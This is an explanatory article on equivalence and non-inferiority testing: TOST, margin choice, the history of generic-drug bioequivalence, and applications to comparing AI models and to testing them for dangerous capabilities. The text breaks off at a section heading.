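# Equivalence and Non-Inferiority Tests: Reversing the Null Hypothesis to Shift the Burden of Proof

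## What a null hypothesis presumes and who benefits when data are scarce

Equivalence tests and non-inferiority tests are statistical methods for showing that a difference is small. An equivalence test supports the claim that two things differ by less than a stated amount in either direction. A non-inferiority test supports the claim that a new thing is not worse than a comparator by that amount or more. Pharmaceutical statisticians developed the first equivalence tests, and other fields later adopted them. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticide risks for the European Union, adopted an equivalence test for field studies in its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*. Anyone who must judge from a limited test whether an AI model can do something dangerous also has to choose whether to use this kind of method.

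An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference, and the researcher needs data to overturn that assumption. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests assume there is a difference large enough to matter, so anyone claiming that a product, a discharge or a model is harmless needs data to show it. The starting assumption often decides the verdict when data are scarce, but rarely changes it when data are plentiful.

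### The parts of a significance test

The null hypothesis is the claim that a tester keeps unless the data count strongly enough against it. The alternative hypothesis is the claim the tester adopts on rejecting the null. Rejecting a true null is a Type I error, and keeping a false one is a Type II error. The significance level is the highest probability of a Type I error that the tester will accept, often 5% by convention. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of getting data at least as inconsistent with it as the data observed. The tester rejects the null when the p-value is no higher than the significance level. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null when a stated alternative is true. A confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 90% or 95%.

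The null hypothesis in a safety test is what the tester presumes about the thing being tested. If it is presumed safe until shown dangerous, the null hypothesis is that it is harmless, whereas if it is presumed dangerous until shown safe, the null hypothesis is that its effect is at or beyond the margin. The margin is the smallest difference that counts as important, and the tester sets it before seeing the data.

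Plainer names for the errors in this setting are "false clearance," which means passing something dangerous, and "false alarm," which means failing something harmless. These names keep their meanings whichever hypothesis is the null, whereas "Type I" and "Type II" swap meanings when the null is reversed, which confuses even careful writers. Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, quotes the environmental economist Talbot Page on toxic chemicals and labels the mistake of judging a dangerous chemical benign a "Type I error." A few lines later, the same label refers to overregulation.

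### Why a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect

When the p-value is above the significance level, the tester keeps the null hypothesis, but this does not show that it is true. A study with few subjects or noisy measurements will usually give a p-value this high whether or not an effect exists.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note for doctors by two medical statisticians, is the standard statement of the point. Its leading example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding varicose veins. A reported calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. If the treatments had differed by the amount the trialists considered clinically worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the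 same chance that a test at the 5% level has when there is no difference. The trial was therefore almost certain to find no significant difference in either case. The trialists concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Similar lapses occurred in other trials. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. They also report that pooled trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, showed a 22% reduction in deaths after heart attacks. Only five of the 24 trials had reached significance individually, so doctors were slow to recognise the drug's value.

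The misreading that counted against a useful treatment in those trials counts in favour of a hazard when the null hypothesis is "no harm". Wintermantel, Osterman and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment*, report an estimate of the power of 63 field and semi-field studies of neonicotinoid insecticides and bees. None had sufficient power to detect a 7% reduction, and fewer than 27% could detect the loss of more than 35% of worker bees. Wintermantel and colleagues suggest that low power may help explain why regulators approved several pesticides that they later banned, though European reviewers also weigh effect sizes and the reliability of each study.

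EFSA notes in its guidance that when a standard test fails to reject the null hypothesis of "no effect", readers often take the result to mean a complete lack of effects. The European Environment Agency describes the same error in research on environmental hazards, where scientists call a non-significant study "negative" and others then read it as evidence that the hazard is absent.

Researchers often defend a claim of no effect by saying that the study was large enough to detect a real one. Campbell and Gustafson (2020) argue in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a non-significant result does not establish that an effect is absent, even if power was supposedly high. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) object to calculating power after the experiment to interpret a non-significant result. Power calculated from the observed effect only restates the p-value and adds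 no information about what the study could have missed. Altman and Bland advised looking at the confidence interval, which shows how large an effect remains compatible with the data.

Their slogan needs a qualification. A clean result is some evidence of safety, to the extent that a dangerous product would probably have produced a different one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's research lab, calculates the strength of this evidence for a benchmark of 520 prompts that draws no harmful output from a model. The clean result is about 14 times as probable if the model misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts as it is if the model misbehaves on 1%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so the clean result is almost no help in distinguishing them. The calculation is correct as long as the prompts behave like independent trials,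 which prompts written to a common template may not.

### A test of 20 hazardous tasks

Suppose evaluators give an AI model 20 independent hazardous tasks, or safe stand-ins for them, and count its successes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a true success rate of 10% is harmless and a rate of 20% is dangerous, so the margin is ten percentage points.

If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes is given by the binomial formula C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. For example, the probability of zero successes is 0.9^20 = 12.2% for the harmless model and 0.8^20 = 1.2% for the dangerous one.

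| Successes out of 20 | Probability at a true rate of 10% | Probability at a true rate of 20% | Verdict under the presumption of safety | Verdict under the presumption of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 1.2% | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | 27.0% | 5.8% | Safe | Dangerous |
| 2 | 28.5% | 13.7% | Safe | Dangerous |
| 3 | 19.0% | 20.5% | Safe | Dangerous |
| 4 | 9.0% | 21.8% | Safe | Dangerous |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 37.0% | Dangerous | Dangerous |

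The verdicts follow from the 5% significance level. Under the presumption of safety, the null hypothesis is a success rate of 10% or less, and the evaluators reject it only if a harmless model would score that high at most 5% of the time. This requires at least five successes, because a model with a 10% rate scores five or more in 4.3% of tests but four or more in 13.3%. Under the presumption of danger, the null hypothesis is a rate of 20% or more, and the evaluators reject it only if a dangerous model would score that low at most 5% of the time. This requires zero successes, because a model with a 20% rate scores one or zero in 6.9% of tests.

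Each presumption keeps one error rare and lets the other grow:

| True success rate | Presumption of safety | Presumption of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (harmless) | False alarm in 4.3% of tests | False alarm in 87.8% of tests |
| 20% (dangerous) | False clearance in 63.0% of tests | False clearance in 1.2% of tests |

If a model succeeds twice, the p-value is 0.61 under the presumption of safety and 0.21 under the presumption of danger, so the result rejects neither null hypothesis. The 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.8% to about 28%, which includes both the harmless and the dangerous value. Evaluators who presume safety will report that the model showed no significant sign of danger, those who presume danger will report that it failed to demonstrate safety, and both will have applied their method correctly.

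### What "burden of proof" means in a test

In hypothesis testing, the burden of proof determines which conclusion stands when the data are inconclusive. A court's burden of persuasion sets how firmly a party must convince a judge or jury that its claim is true. A significance level, by contrast, limits how often a testing procedure errs and, as Adelman notes, does not directly estimate the likelihood that a hypothesis is true.

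In the 20-task test, any score from one to four is inconclusive in this sense. A harmless model scores in that range in 84% of tests and a dangerous one in 62%, so the presumption the evaluators choose before testing usually determines the verdict.

Each presumption discards some of the information in the inconclusive scores. Four successes are 2.4 times as probable from the dangerous model as from the harmless one, yet a model with that score passes under the presumption of safety. One success is 4.7 times as probable from the harmless model as from the dangerous one, yet a model with that score fails under the presumption of danger.

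Scarce data help the tested party (the developer, manufacturer or discharger whose product or conduct is under test) when the null hypothesis presumes safety and hurt it when the null presumes danger. If the test is cut to 10 tasks and the 5% level is kept, evaluators who presume safety need four successes before they can call the model dangerous. A model with a 20% success rate then escapes detection in 88% of tests, up from 63%. If the evaluators presume danger, no score can clear a model, because even a dangerous one scores zero out of 10 in 10.7% of tests, which is above the 5% limit.

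*The Case for Pyriproxyfen as a Potential Cause for Microcephaly* (2017) argues that when approval brings sales and the null hypothesis is "no toxicity", a company has a financial incentive to run small studies. The paper's main thesis, about an insecticide and birth defects, remains in dispute, but the incentive exists regardless because small studies are less likely to detect harm. Whether companies act on it is an empirical question. Conversely, when the null hypothesis is that a product is dangerous, a rival or opponent who wants it kept off the market has no reason to want a larger study.

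### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

Complaints about the usual presumption go back at least to the 1970s in environmental policy. Page argued in 1978 that wrongly accepting the benign hypothesis about a toxic chemical can be catastrophic, while wrongly accepting the catastrophic hypothesis means losing only the chemical's modest benefits. According to Adelman, Page found two faults in standard statistics: it guards against overregulation when underregulation is the graver risk, and it places the scientific burden on those who want a regulation by assuming that no harm exists. Adelman calls this the "benign-until-proven-guilty" presumption. He accepts that it can be a poor fit for environmental decisions, but he attributes the problem to convention. The mathematics does not require the null hypothesis to be "no harm", and an equivalence test reverses it.

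By the mid-1980s the contrast had its present names, "proof of safety" and "proof of hazard". Bross published "Why Proof of Safety is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard" in *Biometrics* in 1985, and Millard published "Proof of Safety vs. Proof of Hazard" there in 1987.

In the 20-task test, safety is harder to prove than hazard, as Bross's title claims. At the same 5% level, a dangerous model is proved hazardous in 37% of tests, while a harmless one is proved safe in only 12%. Much of that gap arises because the number of successes must be a whole number. Clearing a model only if it has zero successes gives an error rate of 1.2%, well below the permitted 5%. If the evaluators also cleared models with one success, the error rate would rise to 6.9%, and a harmless model would pass in 39% of tests. How much harder it is to prove safety depends on the rates, the margin and the error limits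 the tester chooses.

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can prove safety. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation*, an article on American chemicals law, says a new substance can be presumed unsafe until proven safe, or safe until proven unsafe. It then draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that a single harmful instance refutes "substance X is safe", while no number of harmless instances establishes it. On this view, the best a tester can do is try plausible worst cases and fail to find harm.

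The objection is sound if "safe" means an effect of exactly zero, which no finite sample can show, as Lakens points out in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. But in 1954, well before the regulatory debate, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether two means differ by more than "an amount specified to represent the smallest difference of practical interest". The null hypothesis is then that the effect is at least as large as this margin, and data can refute it at a known error rate. Campbell and Gustafson write this reversed null hypothesis for an effect θ and a margin Δ as θ ≤ −Δ or θ ≥ Δ. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to reject effects that are too low and another to reject effects that are too high.

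## The two one-sided tests procedure, step by step

In TOST, the analyst applies an ordinary one-sided test to each half of the reversed null hypothesis and concludes equivalence only after rejecting both halves.

### The hypotheses, the statistics and the rule

Let θ be the true difference between two things, such as the accuracy of an old model minus that of a new one, and let Δ be the margin. The null hypotheses are:

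- Lower null: θ ≤ −Δ
- Upper null: θ ≥ Δ

A study supplies an estimated difference d and a standard error SE, which measures how much d would typically vary if someone repeated the study. The test statistics count how many standard errors separate the estimate from each edge of the margin:

- Lower test: (d + Δ) / SE
- Upper test: (Δ − d) / SE

The tester rejects each null hypothesis when its statistic exceeds a critical value. At the 5% level, this value is 1.645 in large samples and higher in small ones, where the standard error is itself uncertain. If either statistic falls short, the tester keeps the reversed null and has not shown equivalence.

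These are ordinary t-tests with a shifted reference point. As *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains, the usual t-test compares the difference with zero, so no margin appears in its formula. Penn State's *Statistical Inference*, a page of course notes, describes the lower test as a test of non-inferiority and the upper test as one of non-superiority. (The test statistics printed there contain sign errors, so readers should not copy them.)

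Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out a more general form of the procedure for drug studies, in which the limits need not be equally far from zero. He wrote that the limits should be chosen by experts in medicine and pharmacy, "not by the statistician!" He also stressed that a failed equivalence test does not show that two products differ, because another study of the same products could still establish equivalence.

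### Why two tests at 5% need no correction

Researchers who run several tests usually apply a stricter significance level to each one, because every test adds a chance of a false positive and a single false positive is often enough to support a claim. TOST doesn't need this correction, because researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests reject their null hypotheses.

If the true difference is exactly Δ, the smallest difference that counts as important on the high side, then the upper null is true. Falsely claiming equivalence would require rejecting it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the lower test to reject as well cannot increase this probability. The same reasoning applies if the true difference is −Δ. The difference cannot be at both edges at once, so at most one null is true, and the risk of a false claim never exceeds 5%. Statisticians call this procedure an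 intersection-union test.

Both tests reject at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The lower test rejects when d − 1.645 × SE is above −Δ, and the upper test rejects when d + 1.645 × SE is below Δ. These two quantities are the ends of the interval.

The 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, and only one end can produce a false claim of equivalence for any given true difference, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. Requiring the 95% interval to fit within the margins would mean running each test at 2.5%. In general, tests at level α correspond to a 1 − 2α interval.

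### Two versions of a model on 1,000 items

Suppose a developer updates a model and wants to show that its accuracy has not changed by an important amount. The old and new versions answer the same 1,000 items. The old version is right and the new one wrong on 50 items, and the reverse is true on 44. On the other 906, both are right or both are wrong.

The difference in accuracy, old minus new, is (50 − 44) / 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points. To calculate its standard error, we score each item +1 if only the old version is right, −1 if only the new version is right and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 94/1,000 − 0.006², or 0.09396. The standard error is the square root of 0.09396 / 1,000, which is 0.00969, or about 0.97 percentage points.

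| Test | Statistic | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test of no difference | 0.62 | 0.54 | Not significant |
| Margin of 2 points, lower test | 2.68 | 0.004 | Rejects |
| Margin of 2 points, upper test | 1.44 | 0.07 | Does not reject |
| Margin of 3 points, lower test | 3.71 | 0.0001 | Rejects |
| Margin of 3 points, upper test | 2.48 | 0.007 | Rejects |

The larger of the two one-sided p-values decides the outcome, and researchers commonly report only that one. Here the tests show equivalence within 3 points (p = 0.007) but not within 2 (p = 0.07). The 90% interval, which runs from −1.0 to 2.2 points, leads to the same conclusions because it fits inside ±3 but not inside ±2.

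These data are compatible with a loss of slightly more than 2 points, but a developer who ran only the ordinary test might report that the update made no difference. If a loss of that size matters, the developer needs more items.

### Different or not, equivalent or not

The ordinary test and TOST have different null hypotheses, so their results can combine in four ways. Every row of the table below uses a margin of 2 points. The first three rows also have the same observed difference, 0.6 points, and the same rate of disagreement between versions.

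| Items | Right only for old / new | 90% interval (points) | Ordinary p-value | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 / 44 | −1.0 to 2.2 | 0.54 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 250 / 220 | −0.1 to 1.3 | 0.17 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,000 / 880 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.006 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 60 / 34 | 1.0 to 4.2 | 0.007 | Yes | Not shown |

With 1,000 items and a difference of 0.6 points, the result is inconclusive. With 5,000 items, the data rule out an important difference but leave open whether there is any difference. With 20,000 items, the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen margin. The difference in the last row is also real, but it may or may not be large enough to matter.

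A result that is "different yet equivalent" is common in large samples, though people often find it contradictory. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight of the benchmark's puzzle types use the same generator in both languages, so a gap in a model's accuracy should reflect the language. Choi and colleagues set a margin of 10 percentage points in advance. All 12 models that scored above a minimum overall were equivalent in the two languages within that margin.

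For three of these puzzle types, each English item had a matching Korean item, which gave 900 pairs per model. On an ordinary paired test, the gap between languages was significant for EXAONE-4.0, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The largest gap was 4.8 points. All four models still passed the equivalence test on the same pairs.

Choi and colleagues did not correct the paired differences for testing 12 models, and none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction. The full set of 2,400 items per language gives stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, a difference with a p-value of about 0.0005 in an ordinary two-sample test. Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.3% and 53.5%, with a p-value of about 0.0008. Both differences would remain significant after correction, so at least these two models do perform differently in the two languages,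 though by less than the margin.

However, a 10-point margin is wide. Choi and colleagues took it from the tolerance they had used to sort puzzles by difficulty. On the English versions of the same puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and Gemini 3.1 scored 75.8%. The 90% interval for that 7.6-point gap extends only to about 9.5 points, so these two models would also count as equivalent to each other.

TOST as described here also compares only averages. The two versions in the 1,000-item example disagree on 94 items, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the versions are still equivalent within 3 points. If some of those items tested dangerous abilities, an evaluator would want to know which ones had changed. Drug studies have a similar limitation. According to *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs*, similar average absorption of two formulations does not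 guarantee that their absorption varies equally from dose to dose in the same person.

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) report a machine translation example in which documents received equivalent scores despite differing in coherence. Professional translators gave coherent translated documents an average of 86.1 out of 100, and documents stitched together from several systems' output an average of 86.9. These averages were equivalent within a pre-set margin of 3 points. But when three raters saw matched passages side by side, they picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator in 87% of trials.

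### The older practice and Schuirmann's comparison

TOST came out of a problem with generic drugs. Two tablets can contain the same dose of the same drug and still deliver different amounts to the bloodstream. The history in *Bioequivalence* begins with poisonings from the heart drug digoxin in the early 1970s. Generic versions were then spreading in the United States, and a British manufacturer had changed its production process and unintentionally increased how much of the drug its tablets delivered. Regulators needed a way to decide whether two products had similar bioavailability, meaning the rate and extent to which the drug reaches the bloodstream.

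Wilfred Westlake, a statistician at the drug company SmithKline, proposed using confidence intervals to judge equivalence. One type of interval is still named after him and has to be calculated iteratively, according to *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures*. Schuirmann credits Westlake with also recommending a simpler check, which is whether the ordinary 90% confidence interval lies within the equivalence limits.

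Many companies instead tested for a difference at the 5% level and, if the result was not significant, estimated the study's power to detect an important difference. If the estimate was at least 80%, they concluded that the products were equivalent. Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called this the "power approach" and compared it with TOST.

His simplest objection was that a more precise study can fail the power approach when a less precise one passes. He took a small study with limits of ±20 units and an observed difference of 10 units. With a standard error of 6, the products count as equivalent under the power approach. With a standard error of 2, they do not, because the difference is statistically significant. TOST reverses both verdicts, because a difference of 20 units can be ruled out only with the smaller standard error.

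The same thing happens in the table of model versions above. With 5,000 items, the difference is not significant and the power to detect a 2-point gap is above 99%, so the developer would conclude equivalence under the power approach. If the developer collected 20,000 items and observed the same difference, they could no longer draw that conclusion, even though the 90% interval would have narrowed to between 0.2 and 1.0 points.

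Schuirmann also calculated how often each method would wrongly declare equivalence when the true difference was exactly at the limit. TOST's rate never exceeded the chosen level. The power approach's worst-case rate was about 6% in a study with 10 degrees of freedom (roughly 12 volunteers), 9.6% with 40 and 11.9% with 100, and it approached 20% as studies grew larger. Users of the power approach tended to assume that the rate was 5%, from the significance level, or 20%, from the 80% power requirement, but it was usually neither.

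The power approach was also poor at recognising products that really were equivalent. In a very precise study, it would pass identical products 95% of the time but would almost never pass products whose true difference was 60% of the limit. Schuirmann found that it was better than TOST at recognising equivalent products only where its rate of false equivalence was above 5%. When he allowed TOST the same error rate, TOST did at least as well everywhere.

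### The 80% to 125% rule

In 1992 the FDA issued guidance that made the interval form of TOST the standard for generic drugs. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average bioavailability to the original drug's must lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

The limits of 80% and 125% look lopsided because they apply to a ratio. Statisticians usually analyse bioavailability on a logarithmic scale, where these limits are equally far from zero because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. It therefore does not matter which product goes on top of the ratio. A common earlier criterion of plus or minus 20%, or 80% to 120%, is not symmetric on that scale.

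*Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes how such a study runs. Between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both products. Half take the generic first and half take the original first, with a gap between doses long enough for the drug to leave the body. Researchers draw blood samples after each dose, calculate measures such as total exposure over time, take their logarithms and apply TOST.

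The whole interval has to fit inside the limits, so the rule does not allow a generic to deliver 20% less of the drug on average. Suppose a study has 24 volunteers, and blood levels vary by about 25% within the same person. By Schuirmann's formula for the standard error, the estimated ratio must then fall between about 90% and 111% for the interval to fit. In a larger or less noisy study, the estimate could be somewhat closer to the limits.

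### The objection that TOST is too conservative

When a study is small or noisy, TOST is stricter than its 5% level suggests. If 1.645 standard errors exceed the margin, the 90% interval is wider than the equivalence range. No result can then show equivalence, so the chances of a false claim and of a correct one are both zero. With 250 items instead of 1,000 and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. The interval would extend 3.2 points on each side, so two versions with identical scores would fail a test with a 3-point margin.

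In the early 1980s, Anderson and Hauck proposed a test that is more powerful than TOST. Its p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values, whereas TOST uses the larger of them. In the 1,000-item example with a 2-point margin, the results are nearly the same, with a p-value of 0.071 for their test and 0.074 for TOST.

The two tests can disagree sharply when a study is very noisy. Schuirmann gave a hypothetical study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40. It provides almost no evidence against either null, and TOST's p-value of 0.44 reflects this. Anderson and Hauck's test gives 0.04, which would count as proof of equivalence. Their test can even support a conclusion of equivalence when the estimated difference is outside the limits, and its true error rate can exceed 5%. Schuirmann replied that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study", and that such a study should have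 no chance of establishing equivalence. He accepted that their test had real advantages in moderately noisy studies, and suggested that a compromise might be best.

In *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997) removed the problem with the error rate by constructing a test that keeps to the 5% level and is more powerful than TOST whatever the true difference. In one of their settings, with a standard error of 0.55 times the margin, it was almost twice as likely as TOST to declare identical treatments equivalent.

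Their test allows a claim of equivalence however noisy the study is, and statisticians criticised it for this when Hwang presented an early version in 1993. Brown and colleagues answered that they had looked for a fundamental reason to forbid such claims and found none, and that any test without this property must lose nearly all its power when the noise is large. For readers who were still uneasy, they offered two trimmed versions that still improve on TOST. One caps the amount of noise, and the other does not allow a claim of equivalence when the estimate is outside the margin.

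They acknowledge, though, that the improvement is negligible when the standard error is below 0.4 times the margin or when the test's power is above 80%, which is common in well-designed studies. The extra power is useful mainly when researchers have underestimated how noisy their data would be, which is a weak reason to replace TOST where the tested party has to prove safety. That party could run a larger study instead, and reversing the null is partly meant to encourage this. How many more subjects or items the study needs depends on the margin and the true difference.

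### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

A yes-or-no verdict discards much of what a study found, so researchers can also report the smallest margin for which TOST would have shown equivalence. This margin is the absolute value of whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero. In the 1,000-item example, the developer could report that the data rule out a difference of more than 2.2 points in either direction at the 5% level. That would satisfy readers who care about a 3-point change, but not those who care about a 2-point change.

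In the NOLLI results, all 12 models were "equivalent within 10 points", but the published accuracies imply that equivalence would still hold at margins as small as about 2.8 points for GPT-5.5 and about 7.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A reader who considers a 5-point gap between languages important would accept equivalence for GPT-5.5 but not for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, also reported a bound on the size of an effect. Ferrara asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computation, and they did no better than guessing. An equivalence test showed that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points on a standard measure of discrimination. Ferrara argues that this turns a failure to detect an effect into a limit on how large the effect can be.

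The tightest margin is safe to report as a bound, since the true difference will exceed it in at most 5% of repeated studies, but presenting it as a margin chosen in advance is misleading. Campbell and Gustafson point out that a researcher who sets the margin just beyond the end of the interval will claim equivalence every time, however poor the data, so passing the test is not evidence of equivalence.

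Campbell and Gustafson also discuss advice from a European drug committee that would let researchers narrow the margin after a study but not widen it. If a study with limits of 80% and 125% produced an interval from 90% to 115%, the researchers could claim the narrower range. If the interval ran from 75% to 120%, they could not widen the limits to fit it. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this rewards researchers for naming the widest margin they can at the start and shrinking it later.

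A claim based on the tightest margin is also hard to reproduce. Campbell and Gustafson cite an argument by Ng that if researchers test many margins and claim the narrowest one that succeeds, a second trial may confirm the claim only about half the time. If the true difference between the model versions is 0.6 points, a second test on 1,000 new items would have an even lower chance, about 39%, of showing equivalence within 2.2 points. A developer who wants a claim that others can confirm needs a wider margin, justified by how large a difference would matter.

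## Non-inferiority tests and the choice of margin

A non-inferiority test is one half of TOST. It is used to rule out differences only in the harmful direction, so a new product that is much better than its comparator passes easily.

### One null hypothesis and one confidence bound

In drug trials the comparator is usually an established treatment, which trialists call the active control. Let C be the benefit of the control, T the benefit of the new drug and M the margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the hypotheses as:

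- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by the margin or more)
- Alternative hypothesis: C − T < M (the new drug is better, or worse by less than the margin)

Trialists calculate a confidence interval for C − T and claim non-inferiority if its upper end is below M. Regulators usually want a two-sided 95% interval, so the risk of a false claim is at most 2.5%, half the risk they accept for generic drugs.

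A non-inferior drug can be demonstrably worse than the control, just as two things can be different yet equivalent. The FDA therefore warns readers not to take "non-inferior" to mean "as effective as".

### From "not less effective" to "not more harmful"

For a safety question, the tester measures harm instead of benefit and reverses the subtraction. The null hypothesis becomes "new minus comparator ≥ M", and the new thing passes if the upper end of the interval for its extra harm is below M. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term "non-inferior safety" for showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness.

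Suppose evaluators give an old and a new AI model 1,000 independent attempts each at hazardous tasks and set a margin of 5 percentage points. The old model succeeds 150 times and the new one 160 times. The difference is 1.0 point, its standard error is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2 points. The new model passes because the interval excludes an increase of 5 points or more.

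If the new model had succeeded only 100 times, the interval would run from −7.9 to −2.1. The model would pass this test too, but it would fail an equivalence test with the same margin because the interval extends below −5. Nobody objects to a model that is less dangerous than its comparator, so the second half of TOST would only produce false alarms. (A surprisingly low score can mean that the test was too weak to bring out the model's ability, which a later section takes up.)

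The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a non-inferiority comparison. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code must have independent outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, unless they cannot secure any after reasonable efforts or the model is "already proven comparably safe". ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* quotes the wording of the second exception as "similarly safe or safer", which is one-sided. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk, gives the example of a company that shows that one model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a sibling model trained at the same time.

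### How a wide margin can undo a reversed null

Reversing the null makes the tested party supply the data, but the margin determines how large an increase the data must rule out. In the 1,000-attempt example, a model whose true success rate had risen from 15% to 20% would pass 2.5% of tests with a 5-point margin and about 84% with a 10-point margin. Both tests take danger as the null hypothesis and use the same significance level, but the wider margin gives little protection to evaluators who care about a 5-point rise.

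Those who must show non-inferiority have a reason to prefer wide margins, because a narrow margin requires a larger study. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, found that the chosen margins did not protect against a loss of treatment effect on average. It suggests that some trialists may set wide margins to save time and money. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes trials of coronary stents and heart valves with relative margins above 1.5, so a new device could cause over 50% more bad outcomes and still count as non-inferior. Many of these devices had no clear advantage to offset such a loss.

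Regulators disagree about how much feasibility should influence the margin. The European Medicines Agency says that if no feasible trial can rule out an important difference, researchers should admit this and not set an "achievable" margin. The FDA is more accommodating, acknowledging that large heart-disease trials rarely use a margin stricter than half the control's effect, even where a stricter one might be clinically reasonable, because the trial would become too big to run.

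### Deriving a margin from the old drug's benefit

Drug regulators try to limit this freedom by tying the margin to evidence about the control. They use non-inferiority trials mainly when giving a placebo would be unethical because it would deny patients a treatment that prevents death or irreversible injury. The trial must then show indirectly that the new drug would have worked better than a placebo.

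The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Pool past trials of the control against placebo, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the control's benefit.
2. Take the end of the interval closest to no benefit. The FDA calls this value M1. It is the largest margin that can show that the new drug works at all.
3. Decide what share of that benefit the new drug must preserve. The share it may lose is the clinical margin, M2.
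4. Run the new trial, and check whether the 95% interval for C − T lies entirely below M2.

In an example from the European draft, the control beats placebo by 13 units, with an interval from 10 to 16. M1 is the lower end of that interval, 10. If the new drug must preserve 60% of M1, it may lose 40%, so M2 is 4.

Suppose a new drug performs 1 unit worse than the control. If the interval for the shortfall runs from −1.7 to 3.7, the drug passes. If it runs from −3 to 5, the trial shows that the drug has some effect (5 is below 10) but not that it preserves 60% of the control's effect. A margin based on the average benefit of 13 would have been 5.2, and the drug would have passed in the second case too. Using the conservative end of the interval for the control's benefit makes the tested party bear the uncertainty about the old drug as well as the new one.

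The FDA used this method for reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled trials showed that the older drug streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. The agency required reteplase to preserve half of that lower bound, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out a mortality increase of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

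The anticoagulant ximelagatran failed to show non-inferiority to warfarin under a margin based on warfarin's earlier trials. In six placebo-controlled trials, warfarin had cut the rate of strokes and other clots to 0.361 times the placebo rate, with a confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. If the true figure were the upper limit, 0.527, patients on an ineffective drug would have 1 / 0.527, or about 1.9, times as many events as patients on warfarin. Preserving half of warfarin's effect on a logarithmic scale gave a margin of 1.378. In the SPORTIF V trial, the estimated ratio of the event rate on ximelagatran to that on warfarin was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12, so the upper limit exceeded the margin.

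An ordinary test of those results finds no significant difference (p is about 0.13), but the data are also consistent with ximelagatran having none of warfarin's benefit.

Some drugs cannot serve as a comparator. By 1993, researchers had run six large trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. When the FDA pooled them, the estimated risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes the possibility of no benefit. A non-inferiority margin is chosen to preserve a share of the comparator's effect, so no margin could be set for aspirin without a reliable effect.

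### The dispute over the clinical margin

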